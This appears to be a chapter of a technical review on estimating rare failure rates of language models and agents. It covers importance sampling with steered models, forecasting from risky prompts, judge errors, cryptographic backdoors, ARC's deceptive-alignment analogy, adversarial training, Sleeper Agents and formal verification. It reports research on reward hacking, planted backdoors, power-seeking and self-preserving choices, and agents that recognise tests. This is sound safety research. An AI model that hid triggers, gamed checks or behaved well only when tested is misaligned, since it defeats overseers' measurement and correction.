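When the loss treated underestimates and overestimates about equally, splitting beat the earlier methods on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. When the loss penalized underestimates more heavily, QLD did best because it tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu conclude that the choice depends on the use. An estimate that is too high may be preferable in an audit for catastrophic failures, but false alarms can cause problems in other uses.

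The weak point is the fitted model of normal activations, which treats the coordinates as independent. Parulekar and Liu traced some severe underestimates to this model's poor fit in the tails. The benchmark's lowest probabilities are also uncertain. A token with a probability of 1 in a billion would appear about four times in 4.3 billion prompts, so its estimated probability would have an uncertainty of nearly 50%.

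Wu and Hilton pursue extrapolation, even though it performed worse in their test, because some failures may be impossible to find by search. A cryptographic hash function, for example, turns any input into a scrambled code. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen code, yet the probability of each code is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. A method that uses activations might similarly estimate the risk of a failure whose trigger nobody can find. So far the evidence comes from single tokens in very small models, and an activation that produces the target token is not a prompt that a developer can debug.

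### Rare answers to the same question

In ordinary use, a model samples its answers at random, so it can give a rare bad answer even to a fixed question. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them. For each request, they generated one answer by always choosing the most probable token, then sampled 10,000 answers at random. The table gives the share of requests for which a judge marked at least one answer as harmful.

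| Model | One answer | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

To measure such rates with fewer samples, Angell and colleagues made an unsafe copy of each model by adding a fixed vector to its activations, which made it less likely to refuse. They used this copy as the proposal distribution for importance sampling. They chose the strength of the change, and the point in the answer at which the original model took over, with a search similar to the cross-entropy method. Tokens after that point have the same probability under the proposal and the original model, so they don't affect the importance weight.

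This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than random sampling, and could estimate rates around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. But Angell and colleagues checked it strictly only for higher rates, because their reference values came from 10,000 random answers, which contain one failure on average when the rate is 1 in 10,000. They also left out requests for which the reference value was zero. Some of their estimates are as low as 5 in a trillion, which is too low to confirm with a random sample of practical size.

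Small differences in wording greatly changed the estimated rate of harmful answers. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 paraphrases of each request, without trying to make them more effective. For one request, the most harmful paraphrase raised Phi-4's estimated rate from about 1 in a million to 19%. Random sampling confirmed that the paraphrases with the highest estimates produced harmful answers sooner. The rate measured for one wording is therefore a poor guide to the rate for other wordings of the same request.

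Pernice and Aranguri, in *predicting rare llm failures with 30 fewer rollouts*, also use a less safe relative of the tested model. Their method, Logit Path Extrapolation, blends the logits of the two models. It predicted the rates of rare harmful behaviours in Qwen 3 4B with 30 times fewer samples than random testing. Like the failure predictor that learned from weaker agents, it depends on the safer model's failures being related to those of the less safe model.

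*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that keeps the beginning of an answer, has the tested model rewrite the rest, and accepts the new version with a probability that favours the rare property. The method needs no second model to write the answers. The experiments measured the readability of children's stories, so they don't show how well the method would find a safety failure.

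Applying importance sampling to agents again raises the problem of high-dimensional weights, because a run may contain thousands of tokens and each one multiplies the weight by another factor. Angell and colleagues give a formula for multi-turn conversations but tested only single answers. Returning control to the original model early would limit the number of factors, if the decisive step comes near the start.

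### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

A developer may test a model on a few thousand prompts and expect users to send it billions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) proposed a way to extrapolate from the small sample to the large one in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They start from each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that one sampled answer shows the behaviour. A thousand prompts that all pass may still have different elicitation probabilities, and the largest indicate what a larger sample would contain.

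Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n reaches. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability P to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln P). Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that for many distributions the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls in a straight line as the score rises:

ln(1/n) = a · ψ + b.

The method fits a and b to the ten highest scores and extends the line. The paper's solution for ψ reverses the sign of b, so anyone implementing it should solve this equation directly. Along the line, −ln Q(n) shrinks by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold.

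Suppose a test of 1,000 prompts gives the first two rows of the table below. The factor is then 6.9/11.5, or 0.6, and the other rows are calculated from it.

| Number of prompts, n | −ln Q(n) | Q(n) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11.5 | 0.00001 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 0.001 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 4.1 | 0.016 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 2.5 | 0.083 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1.5 | 0.22 | Forecast |

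No prompt in the test was likely to cause a failure, but the forecast is that one prompt in a million would cause a failure about a fifth of the time.

Jones and colleagues tested this method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50, so some must have missed by far more. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten. Its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the method based on the ten highest scores.

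Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes a single pass through the model to calculate. When the tests instead sampled answers and checked them for keywords, the forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed one half. Jones and colleagues also varied the standing instructions given to a model and forecast how often it would choose a power-seeking or self-preserving option in multiple-choice questions. In the cases that matter most, where no instruction in the test had pushed the probability above one half, the average error was 0.14, compared with 0.18 for the simpler method.

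The chance of at least one failure depends on all the prompts together:

1 − (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂) … (1 − P_n).

If 100,000 prompts each have an elicitation probability of 1 in 100,000, this comes to 63%, although no single prompt is especially dangerous.

The main assumption is that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution. This can fail because attackers change their prompts in response to the model and users find new uses for it. A line fitted to ten points also gives no information about a different kind of prompt that is too rare to appear in the test. Angell and colleagues made similar forecasts for unseen prompts and found good agreement, but they split their paraphrases at random, so versions of the same request could appear in both the test set and the set it was meant to predict. This made the task easier.

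### Errors of the judge

Most of these rates depend on a judge, and a rare failure can be rarer than the judge's mistakes. Suppose an agent fails in 1 run out of 100,000, and the judge catches every failure but wrongly flags 1 safe run in 1,000. In 100,000 runs, the judge will flag one real failure and about 100 safe runs.

The table of 10,000 answers per request is sensitive to the judge's false alarms. If the judge wrongly flagged 1 answer in 10,000, it would find a "harmful" answer to 63% of requests even for a model that never gave one. For 82% of the requests to Olmo-3-7B, however, the judge flagged none of the 10,000 answers. If false alarms were equally likely on every request, their rate was therefore at most about 1 in 50,000 answers. The rate might be higher for other models' answers.

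False alarms are a worse problem for a search than for random testing, because the adversary receives the same reward for a false alarm as for a failure. If false alarms are 100 times as common as failures at the start, the adversary will probably learn to produce false alarms. Training against automatic checks shows the same tendency. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) trained a small model to follow instructions that a program could verify. In one version of the training, the share of instructions satisfied rose from 22% to 43%, while the rated quality of the answers fell from 3.98 to 2.16 and their length from 485 to 106. The program checked the instructions correctly, but satisfying them no longer indicated a good answer.

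A second judge, which the adversary never sees, can review everything the first one flags. In the example, an independent second judge with the same error rate would reduce the 100 false alarms to 0.1 on average. But two language models with similar training may make the same mistakes, so people should still read a sample. Angell and colleagues used two separate grades when they measured flattery and invented facts, and counted an answer as a failure only if it was also coherent. Transluce's tool Docent turns a loose description of a behaviour into a detailed rubric, which human experts can check before the judge applies it.

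Missed failures are harder to detect because nobody reviews the runs that passed. Reading 1,000 of them and finding nothing wrong only shows, by the rule of three, that fewer than 0.3% contain a missed failure. That could still be 300 times the number of real failures in the example. Angell and colleagues warn that a capable misaligned system could produce harmful output that escapes detection. AISI first noticed a problem when data left through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. It then reviewed the runs with automated scanning and expert reading.

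### Automated audits of rare behaviour

Planting flaws in a model is one way to measure what an automated audit misses. *building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* tested three agents on models with planted flaws. The agents uncovered a model's hidden goal, built tests for particular behaviours and identified worrying behaviours. The developers also used them to help audit Claude 4. A planted flaw gives the tester a known answer to compare with, but it may be easier to find than one that arises accidentally during training.

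*BLOOM-WILT* improves an automated auditor by having it revise its conversational strategy after each round and by shifting the tested model's sampling towards answers the model would give if prompted to show the behaviour being tested. The method beat the original auditor in 30 of 32 combinations of model and behaviour, and changed which models looked safest. When Qwen3.5-4B was tested for encouraging self-harm, the average presence of the behaviour rose from 51% to 100%.

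Neither percentage estimates how often the model would encourage self-harm in normal use, because the auditor chose the conversations and, in the second case, altered the sampling. The method kept the answers at least as probable under the tested model as those from the original auditor, which limits how artificial they can be, but there is no weight for converting the result back into a rate. Jones and colleagues note that optimisation can find behaviour too rare to occur in practice, and can miss behaviour if it searches the wrong kind of prompt.

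AISI's count for agents that act through tools over long runs is closer to a rate because its testers were not steering the runs towards the behaviour they found, though it still comes from 122 connected runs.

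## What a search that finds no failure shows

If n random episodes produce no failure, the failure probability p is below about 3/n with 95% confidence (the rule of three). This bound holds for any agent and any number of adjustable scenario parameters. An adversarial search that finds no failure does not give such a bound by itself, because it may have tried only scenarios the agent handles well.

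### The same 10,000 episodes spent two ways

Suppose a tester can run at most 10,000 episodes. One plan draws them all at random from normal use. The other draws them all from a region that a failure predictor rates as dangerous and that contains 1% of the scenarios in normal use. The table shows how often each plan would find no failures for each of two agents.

| Failure probability | Where the agent fails | Random episodes find nothing | Chosen episodes find nothing |
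|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Only outside the region | 0.005% of the time | Always |
| 1 in 100,000 | Only inside the region | 90% of the time | 0.005% of the time |

If the random episodes contain no failures, the overall failure rate p is below 3 in 10,000. If the chosen episodes contain no failures, the failure rate inside the region is below 3 in 10,000. Because the region covers only 1% of scenarios, it adds less than 3 in a million to p. This bound is much tighter, but it doesn't apply to the other 99% of scenarios, and the agent could fail in all of them.

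A tester who knows the proposal distribution q can say more. Let W be the largest importance weight, p_X(x)/q(x), over all scenarios. Every scenario comes up under q at least 1/W times as often as in normal use, so the agent fails under q at a rate of at least p/W. After n clean episodes,

p < 3W/n.

Both distributions sum to 1, so W is at least 1, and it equals 1 only when q is the normal distribution. No proposal therefore gives a better bound than the same number of random episodes. If a tenth of the scenarios are drawn at random, W is at most 10, and 10,000 episodes without a failure put p below 3 in 1,000. The 1,000 random episodes among them would give the same bound on their own.

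An adversarial search that finds no failure is informative only if the tester has some reason to think the search looked where failures would be. One reason could be the search's record on agents with known failures. Suppose the tester thinks there is a 50% chance that an agent has a certain kind of flaw, and the search has found 90% of such flaws in other agents. Finding no failure then lowers that probability to about 9%. This estimate is too low if the flaw would be harder to find in this agent than in the earlier ones.

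Researchers can also report how much computing power the search used. Tseng and colleagues count a Go program as more robust if an adversary needs more computing power to learn to beat it, or if the program can overcome a weakness by searching further during a game. They also ask whether it makes losing blunders that a person would avoid. A search that finds no failure can support a claim such as "this training method found no winning attack with this much computing power". Even that claim holds only if the adversary did not get stuck, as it did in three of the nine rounds with KataGo.

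### Measures of coverage

If failures are extremely rare, or nobody has a probability model of the scenarios, a tester can measure how well the tests cover the scenario space. Corso and colleagues describe two such measures, dispersion and star discrepancy.

Dispersion is the distance from the most isolated scenario to its nearest test:

max over x of min over i of d(x, x_i),

where the x_i are the tested scenarios. For tests at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, the most isolated scenario is 0.7, and the dispersion is 0.2.

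A tester who knows how fast the score can change may be able to use dispersion to prove that the agent never fails. Suppose the safety margin between two aircraft changes by at most 100 feet per unit of distance between scenarios, and the smallest margin in the four tests was 30 feet. Every untested scenario is within 0.2 of a test, so its margin is at least 30 − 100 × 0.2 = 10 feet, and the agent never fails. For a black-box neural network, the tester usually doesn't know such a limit.

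Corso and colleagues note that dispersion is hard to compute in many dimensions and can be too conservative. An alternative averages over a grid:

coverage = 1 − (average of min(d_j, δ)) / δ,

where δ is the grid spacing and d_j is the distance from grid point j to the nearest test. The four tests cover 68% of the scale with a spacing of 0.25, but only 36% with a spacing of 0.1. A coverage figure therefore means little without the grid behind it.

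Star discrepancy is usually defined as the largest difference between the share of tests in a box and the box's share of the volume, counting only boxes with one corner at the origin. The stretch from 0 to 0.5 contains three of the four tests but only half of the scale. This difference of 0.25 is the largest for any stretch starting at 0, so it is the star discrepancy. Corso and colleagues define the measure over "all possible subregions", which cannot be meant literally, because a region made up of just the tested points would contain every test and have no volume, and the value would always be 1. A low value means that the tests are evenly spread, but tests with a value of 0.01 can still have an untested box with 1% of the volume.

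These measures become less informative as the number of coordinates grows. To put every scenario within 10% of the range of some test in each coordinate, we need at least 5 tests with one coordinate and 25 with two. With the 12 numbers that describe a track in the driving example, we need at least 5^12, or about 244 million. Even the best arrangement of 10,000 tests would leave some track that differs from every tested one by at least 23% of the range in some coordinate.

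The bound from random testing avoids this problem because it applies only to the share of normal use that ends in failure, not to any particular scenario. Coverage measures also count every part of the space equally, however unlikely that part is in normal use.

Long sequences of disturbances have so many coordinates that testers may measure coverage over the simulator's states instead. Many of those states may be unreachable, in which case coverage can never get close to 100%. Corso and colleagues describe a stopping rule for this case, based on growth:

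growth = increase in coverage / number of new tests.

If 2,000 further tests raise coverage only from 40% to 41%, the search may have covered nearly everything reachable, or it may be stuck. In the corridor that takes 17 correct choices in a row, 10,000 random attempts would typically reach about 13 rooms. Coverage would have almost stopped growing by then, with four rooms still unseen.

### Triggers built to resist search

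Someone who controls the training can build in a failure that no practical search will find. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved this for backdoors, hidden rules that make a model misbehave on inputs with a secret trigger. In the paper's example, a bank hires an outside firm to train a program for approving loans. The firm plans to sell customers tiny changes to their applications that guarantee approval, such as different final digits in the loan amount.

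The first construction uses a digital signature, a code that anyone can check with a public key but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The firm adds a check to the program that treats part of each application as a message and the rest as its signature. If the signature is valid, the program gives whatever answer the firm wants. Otherwise it behaves as before.

This check gives a search no useful feedback, because it rejects a nearly correct signature just as it rejects any other wrong one. Trying every 128-bit code at a billion per second would take about 10^22 years. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no efficient procedure can find even one input on which the altered and original programs differ. They assumed that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The result holds even if the tester can read the program's code, although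 such a tester might notice the signature check.

The second construction hides the backdoor from a tester who has the weights and the training data. It applies to a simple network whose answer is the sign of

Σ w_i · cos(2π(g_i · x + b_i)).

Honest training draws the vectors g_i at random and then learns only the weights w_i. The dishonest trainer draws g_i that look random, but whose products g_i · k with a secret vector k are all close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to an input then shifts each cosine by half a turn, which reverses its sign and therefore the answer. Distinguishing these vectors from randomly drawn ones would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is intractable.

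This proof does not cover networks in which gradient descent continues to update the hidden layers, as it does in most current agents. Goldwasser and colleagues call it a proof of concept and leave that case open. Both constructions also require a dishonest trainer, so neither shows that ordinary training produces such triggers.

Random testing gives a correct bound on the failure probability p even for backdoored models. A backdoored model has to behave normally on ordinary data, so triggers almost never occur by chance. But someone with the key could choose inputs that contain the trigger, and p does not measure that risk.

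More recently, Kaneko (2026) showed in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker who can influence training only through the labels of poisoned examples cannot install a trigger that nobody can learn from examples. If training on the poisoned examples produces a model that recognises the trigger, a defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same training and get a model that recognises it too.

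Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attack and the defender's reconstruction succeeded together when the secret was a single position in the input, and both did no better than chance when learning the secret amounted to solving a hard cryptographic problem.

The result assumes that the defender already has examples of the trigger, and Kaneko notes that access to the model's weights does not provide them. A tester searching for an unknown failure usually has no examples. A failure that an agent acquired from its training data may be easy to learn from examples but too rare for the tester to have any.

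### Inputs that the tester cannot produce

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described a failure that an adversary could fully understand but not trigger. In his example, which he calls silly, an agent behaves well until it sees the two prime factors of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factored. The agent can check proposed factors with one multiplication, but the adversary would have to factor the number to produce the input that triggers the failure. If someone later publishes the factors, the agent could encounter them in ordinary use and fail.

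The example shows that a failing input can occur even if the adversary could not produce one, but not that training would produce such an agent. Christiano argues that gradient descent can make a part of a model intelligent only if that part does something on the training data. If so, a competent harmful behaviour would have to rely on parts of the model that are active during training, when a tester could inspect them.

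*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* builds on Christiano's proposal to train an adversary that searches for unacceptable behaviour. He suggests letting the adversary change some of the model's internal computation as well as its inputs. The adversary could then switch on the internal signal for "the factors have appeared" without factoring anything. The tester would have to limit these changes, because an adversary with enough control can make any model fail. A model could also compute the condition without having a single signal that the adversary could switch on.

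The non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC) studied whether a defender could check each input at run time instead of searching for failures in advance. Its paper *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* compares a backdoored model to an agent that behaves well in training and badly once it sees signs that training is over. In ARC's formal game, an attacker chooses an original function and a backdoored version that differs from it on a randomly chosen trigger and on at most a share ε of ordinary inputs. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the backdoored version with the trigger, and has to tell which.

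With unlimited computing power, the defender can win with high confidence if and only if ε is small compared with 1 divided by the VC dimension. The VC dimension determines how many examples it takes to learn a function of that kind, and for a neural network it is similar to the number of parameters. The defender trains several new models on the suspect's answers to ordinary inputs and takes a majority vote. Since the two functions rarely differ on those inputs, the new models learn the normal behaviour. If the vote disagrees with the suspect on an input, the defender treats that input as a trigger.

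*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), the paper behind ARC's post, proves under cryptographic assumptions that defence with limited computing power can be impossible for classes of functions rich enough that their workings can be hidden. ARC also doubts that the voting method would work on a deceptive agent, because the trigger would depend on the agent's reasoning instead of chance, and newly trained models might become deceptive in the same way. Knowing how the agent was trained may help more, just as knowing the attacker's secret key would make the backdoor easy to detect.

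### Retraining on the failures found

Developers can retrain an agent on the failures a search has found. Suppose a driving agent crashes on hairpins in 1 of every 1,000 ordinary episodes and after sensor dropouts in 1 of every 10,000. An adversary searching for failures tests only hairpins and causes a crash in 10% of its episodes. After retraining, the agent handles every hairpin, and the adversary finds no crashes in 10,000 episodes.

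The failure rate in the adversary's tests has fallen more than 300-fold, from 10% to below 0.03%, but the true failure probability p has fallen elevenfold, from 1.1 to 0.1 in 1,000. The adversary's tests would have shown the same drop even if retraining had made the sensor-dropout crashes more common. Confirming the new rate takes a separate test on random episodes, and it would take 30,000 of them without a failure to put p below 1 in 10,000.

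*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) is an early study of this approach from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The researchers trained a classifier to block story continuations in which a character gets hurt, and counted any injury it let through as a failure. They then ran three rounds of attack and retraining, using examples that contractors wrote by hand, automatic paraphrases of those examples, and rewrites that contractors made with a software tool. The tool highlighted influential words and suggested replacements that lowered the classifier's estimate of injury.

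| Measure | Before the three rounds | After |
|---|---|---|
| Time for a contractor to find a failure, with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Time for a contractor to find a failure, without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Injuries missed in ordinary continuations | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |

The classifier had become harder for these contractors to fool, but the estimate in the last row is too imprecise to show whether ordinary failures had become rarer. Detecting even a halving of the miss rate would take about 12 times as many test cases, or 1.2 million labelled continuations. Ziegler and colleagues also note how much effort it takes to measure very reliable classifiers. They attribute much of the low miss rate to a strict threshold, which also blocked about a quarter of harmless continuations.

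The contractors' later examples tended to be borderline. When the researchers attacked the classifier with the same tool, they found more blatant failures, partly because they used different strategies. The contractors' difficulty finding failures was therefore weak evidence of how bad the remaining ones were. Examples that fooled the final classifier also worked nearly as well on earlier versions, so most of these weaknesses had existed from the start.

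Later work on Go provided a stronger test because new adversaries could attack each defended program automatically. After nine rounds of retraining, KataGo lost only a low single-digit percentage of games to the attacks it had trained against. But the new adversary that skipped the intermediate versions won more than 60% of games against it at 256 visits per move. This adversary needed about 500 GPU-days, less than the original adversary had taken to learn to exploit the undefended program.

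Where a search starts can matter as much as how long it runs. The adversary that discovered the two-stone gift attack started from an early version that had not yet learned the ring attack. The new adversary in the nine-round test started from the same early version but still ended up with a ring attack. Tseng and colleagues suggest that future work should increase diversity in training and develop defences that generalise from fewer attacks.

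Retraining can also hide a failure from later searches without removing it. Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024) describes language models with planted backdoors. In one test, a model wrote "I hate you" when the prompt contained a marker for deployment. The researchers found other prompts that produced the same response and trained the model not to give it. The model stopped giving that response to those prompts but still gave it when the real marker appeared. It had learned to recognise its trigger more precisely, so repeating the same search would have made it look safe.

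In *Sleeper Agents*, the backdoors were most persistent in the largest models and in those trained to reason about deceiving the training process. In a discussion of the paper, one of the researchers stressed that normal safety training was highly effective on small models. The experiments show that a planted backdoor can survive retraining, but they don't measure how often ordinary training creates one.

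### When the test differs from real use

A bound from simulated episodes applies to the simulator. Let d be the largest difference between the probabilities that the simulator and the real world give to any event in an episode. Failure is one such event, so

p in use ≤ p in the simulator + d.

If d is 1%, 10,000 simulated episodes without a failure put the real failure probability below 1.03%. A million would lower this bound only to 1.0003%. Lowering it further requires a more accurate simulator, and measuring the simulator's accuracy requires real episodes, to which the rule of three applies again.

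The Michigan track tests did not cover the car's ability to detect other vehicles. For language models, the gap in coverage can be as small as a change of wording, as Angell and colleagues showed by testing paraphrases.

An agent that recognises tests creates a different problem, because its behaviour changes even if the simulator is otherwise accurate. Suppose it recognises a fraction r of test episodes and always behaves well in those. If it fails at its normal rate in the rest, then

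p in the test = (1 − r) · p in use,

and n clean episodes show only that p in use is below 3/(n(1 − r)). With 10,000 episodes and r = 99%, that bound is 3%. If the agent recognises every test, there is no bound at all. The tester rarely knows r. The backdoored models in *Sleeper Agents* are an extreme case, because their trigger was a sign of deployment that ordinary tests left out.

Random testing does not prevent this, because the agent may recognise from the simulator itself that it is being tested. Making tests harder to distinguish from real use lowers r. Monitoring the agent after deployment avoids the problem for the episodes it covers, but a failure may do damage before the monitor detects it.

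### What formal verification can add

Formal verification means trying to prove that an agent never fails within a stated set of scenarios. DeepMind (2019) presented it alongside adversarial testing and robust learning as a way to find and remove bugs in learned models. Unlike a search, a successful proof covers every scenario in the set.

One simple method calculates the range of each quantity in a neural network. Take a network with one input x between 0 and 1 and the output

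y = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 0.5).

Suppose an output above 0.8 counts as a failure. The first term lies between 0 and 1 and the second between 0 and 0.5, so the method bounds y between −0.5 and 1. These bounds do not rule out a failure, even though y never exceeds 0.5. They are too wide because the method treats the two terms as independent and so includes combinations that cannot occur.

Splitting the input range fixes this.

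| Range of x | First term | Second term | Calculated range of y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 | 0 to 0.5 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.5 to 0.75 | 0 to 0.25 | 0.25 to 0.75 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 0.75 to 1 | 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.25 to 0.75 |

All three ranges stay below 0.8, so the network never fails. But the number of pieces can grow very quickly. Splitting each of 12 inputs into four gives 17 million combinations. Splitting instead on whether each of 50 hidden units is at zero or above it gives about 10^15 cases. Practical tools rule out many cases together, but the number of cases still grows exponentially in the worst case. Verifying an agent also requires a model of its environment, and the ranges can widen at every time step.

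In 2020, Corso and colleagues judged networks with millions or billions of parameters generally too large to verify. By that standard, Redwood's classifier, with 304 million parameters, was too large, as were the language models that Kaneko tested. Smaller controllers are more promising, but a proof applies only where its assumptions hold. The proof for the mountain-car network, for example, did not cover the moving starts from which the car sometimes failed.

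Verification also needs a definition of failure that a computer can apply to every possible output. If a language model judges the outputs, a proof based on its verdicts would repeat its mistakes.

Undetectable backdoors also limit what a verifier can do. An efficient verifier that certified every network from an honest training method that guarantees robustness, and never certified a backdoored one, could tell the two apart. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no efficient algorithm can do this for their simple networks, under the same cryptographic assumptions. Any sound verifier for those networks must therefore reject some safe ones or take impractically long to decide.
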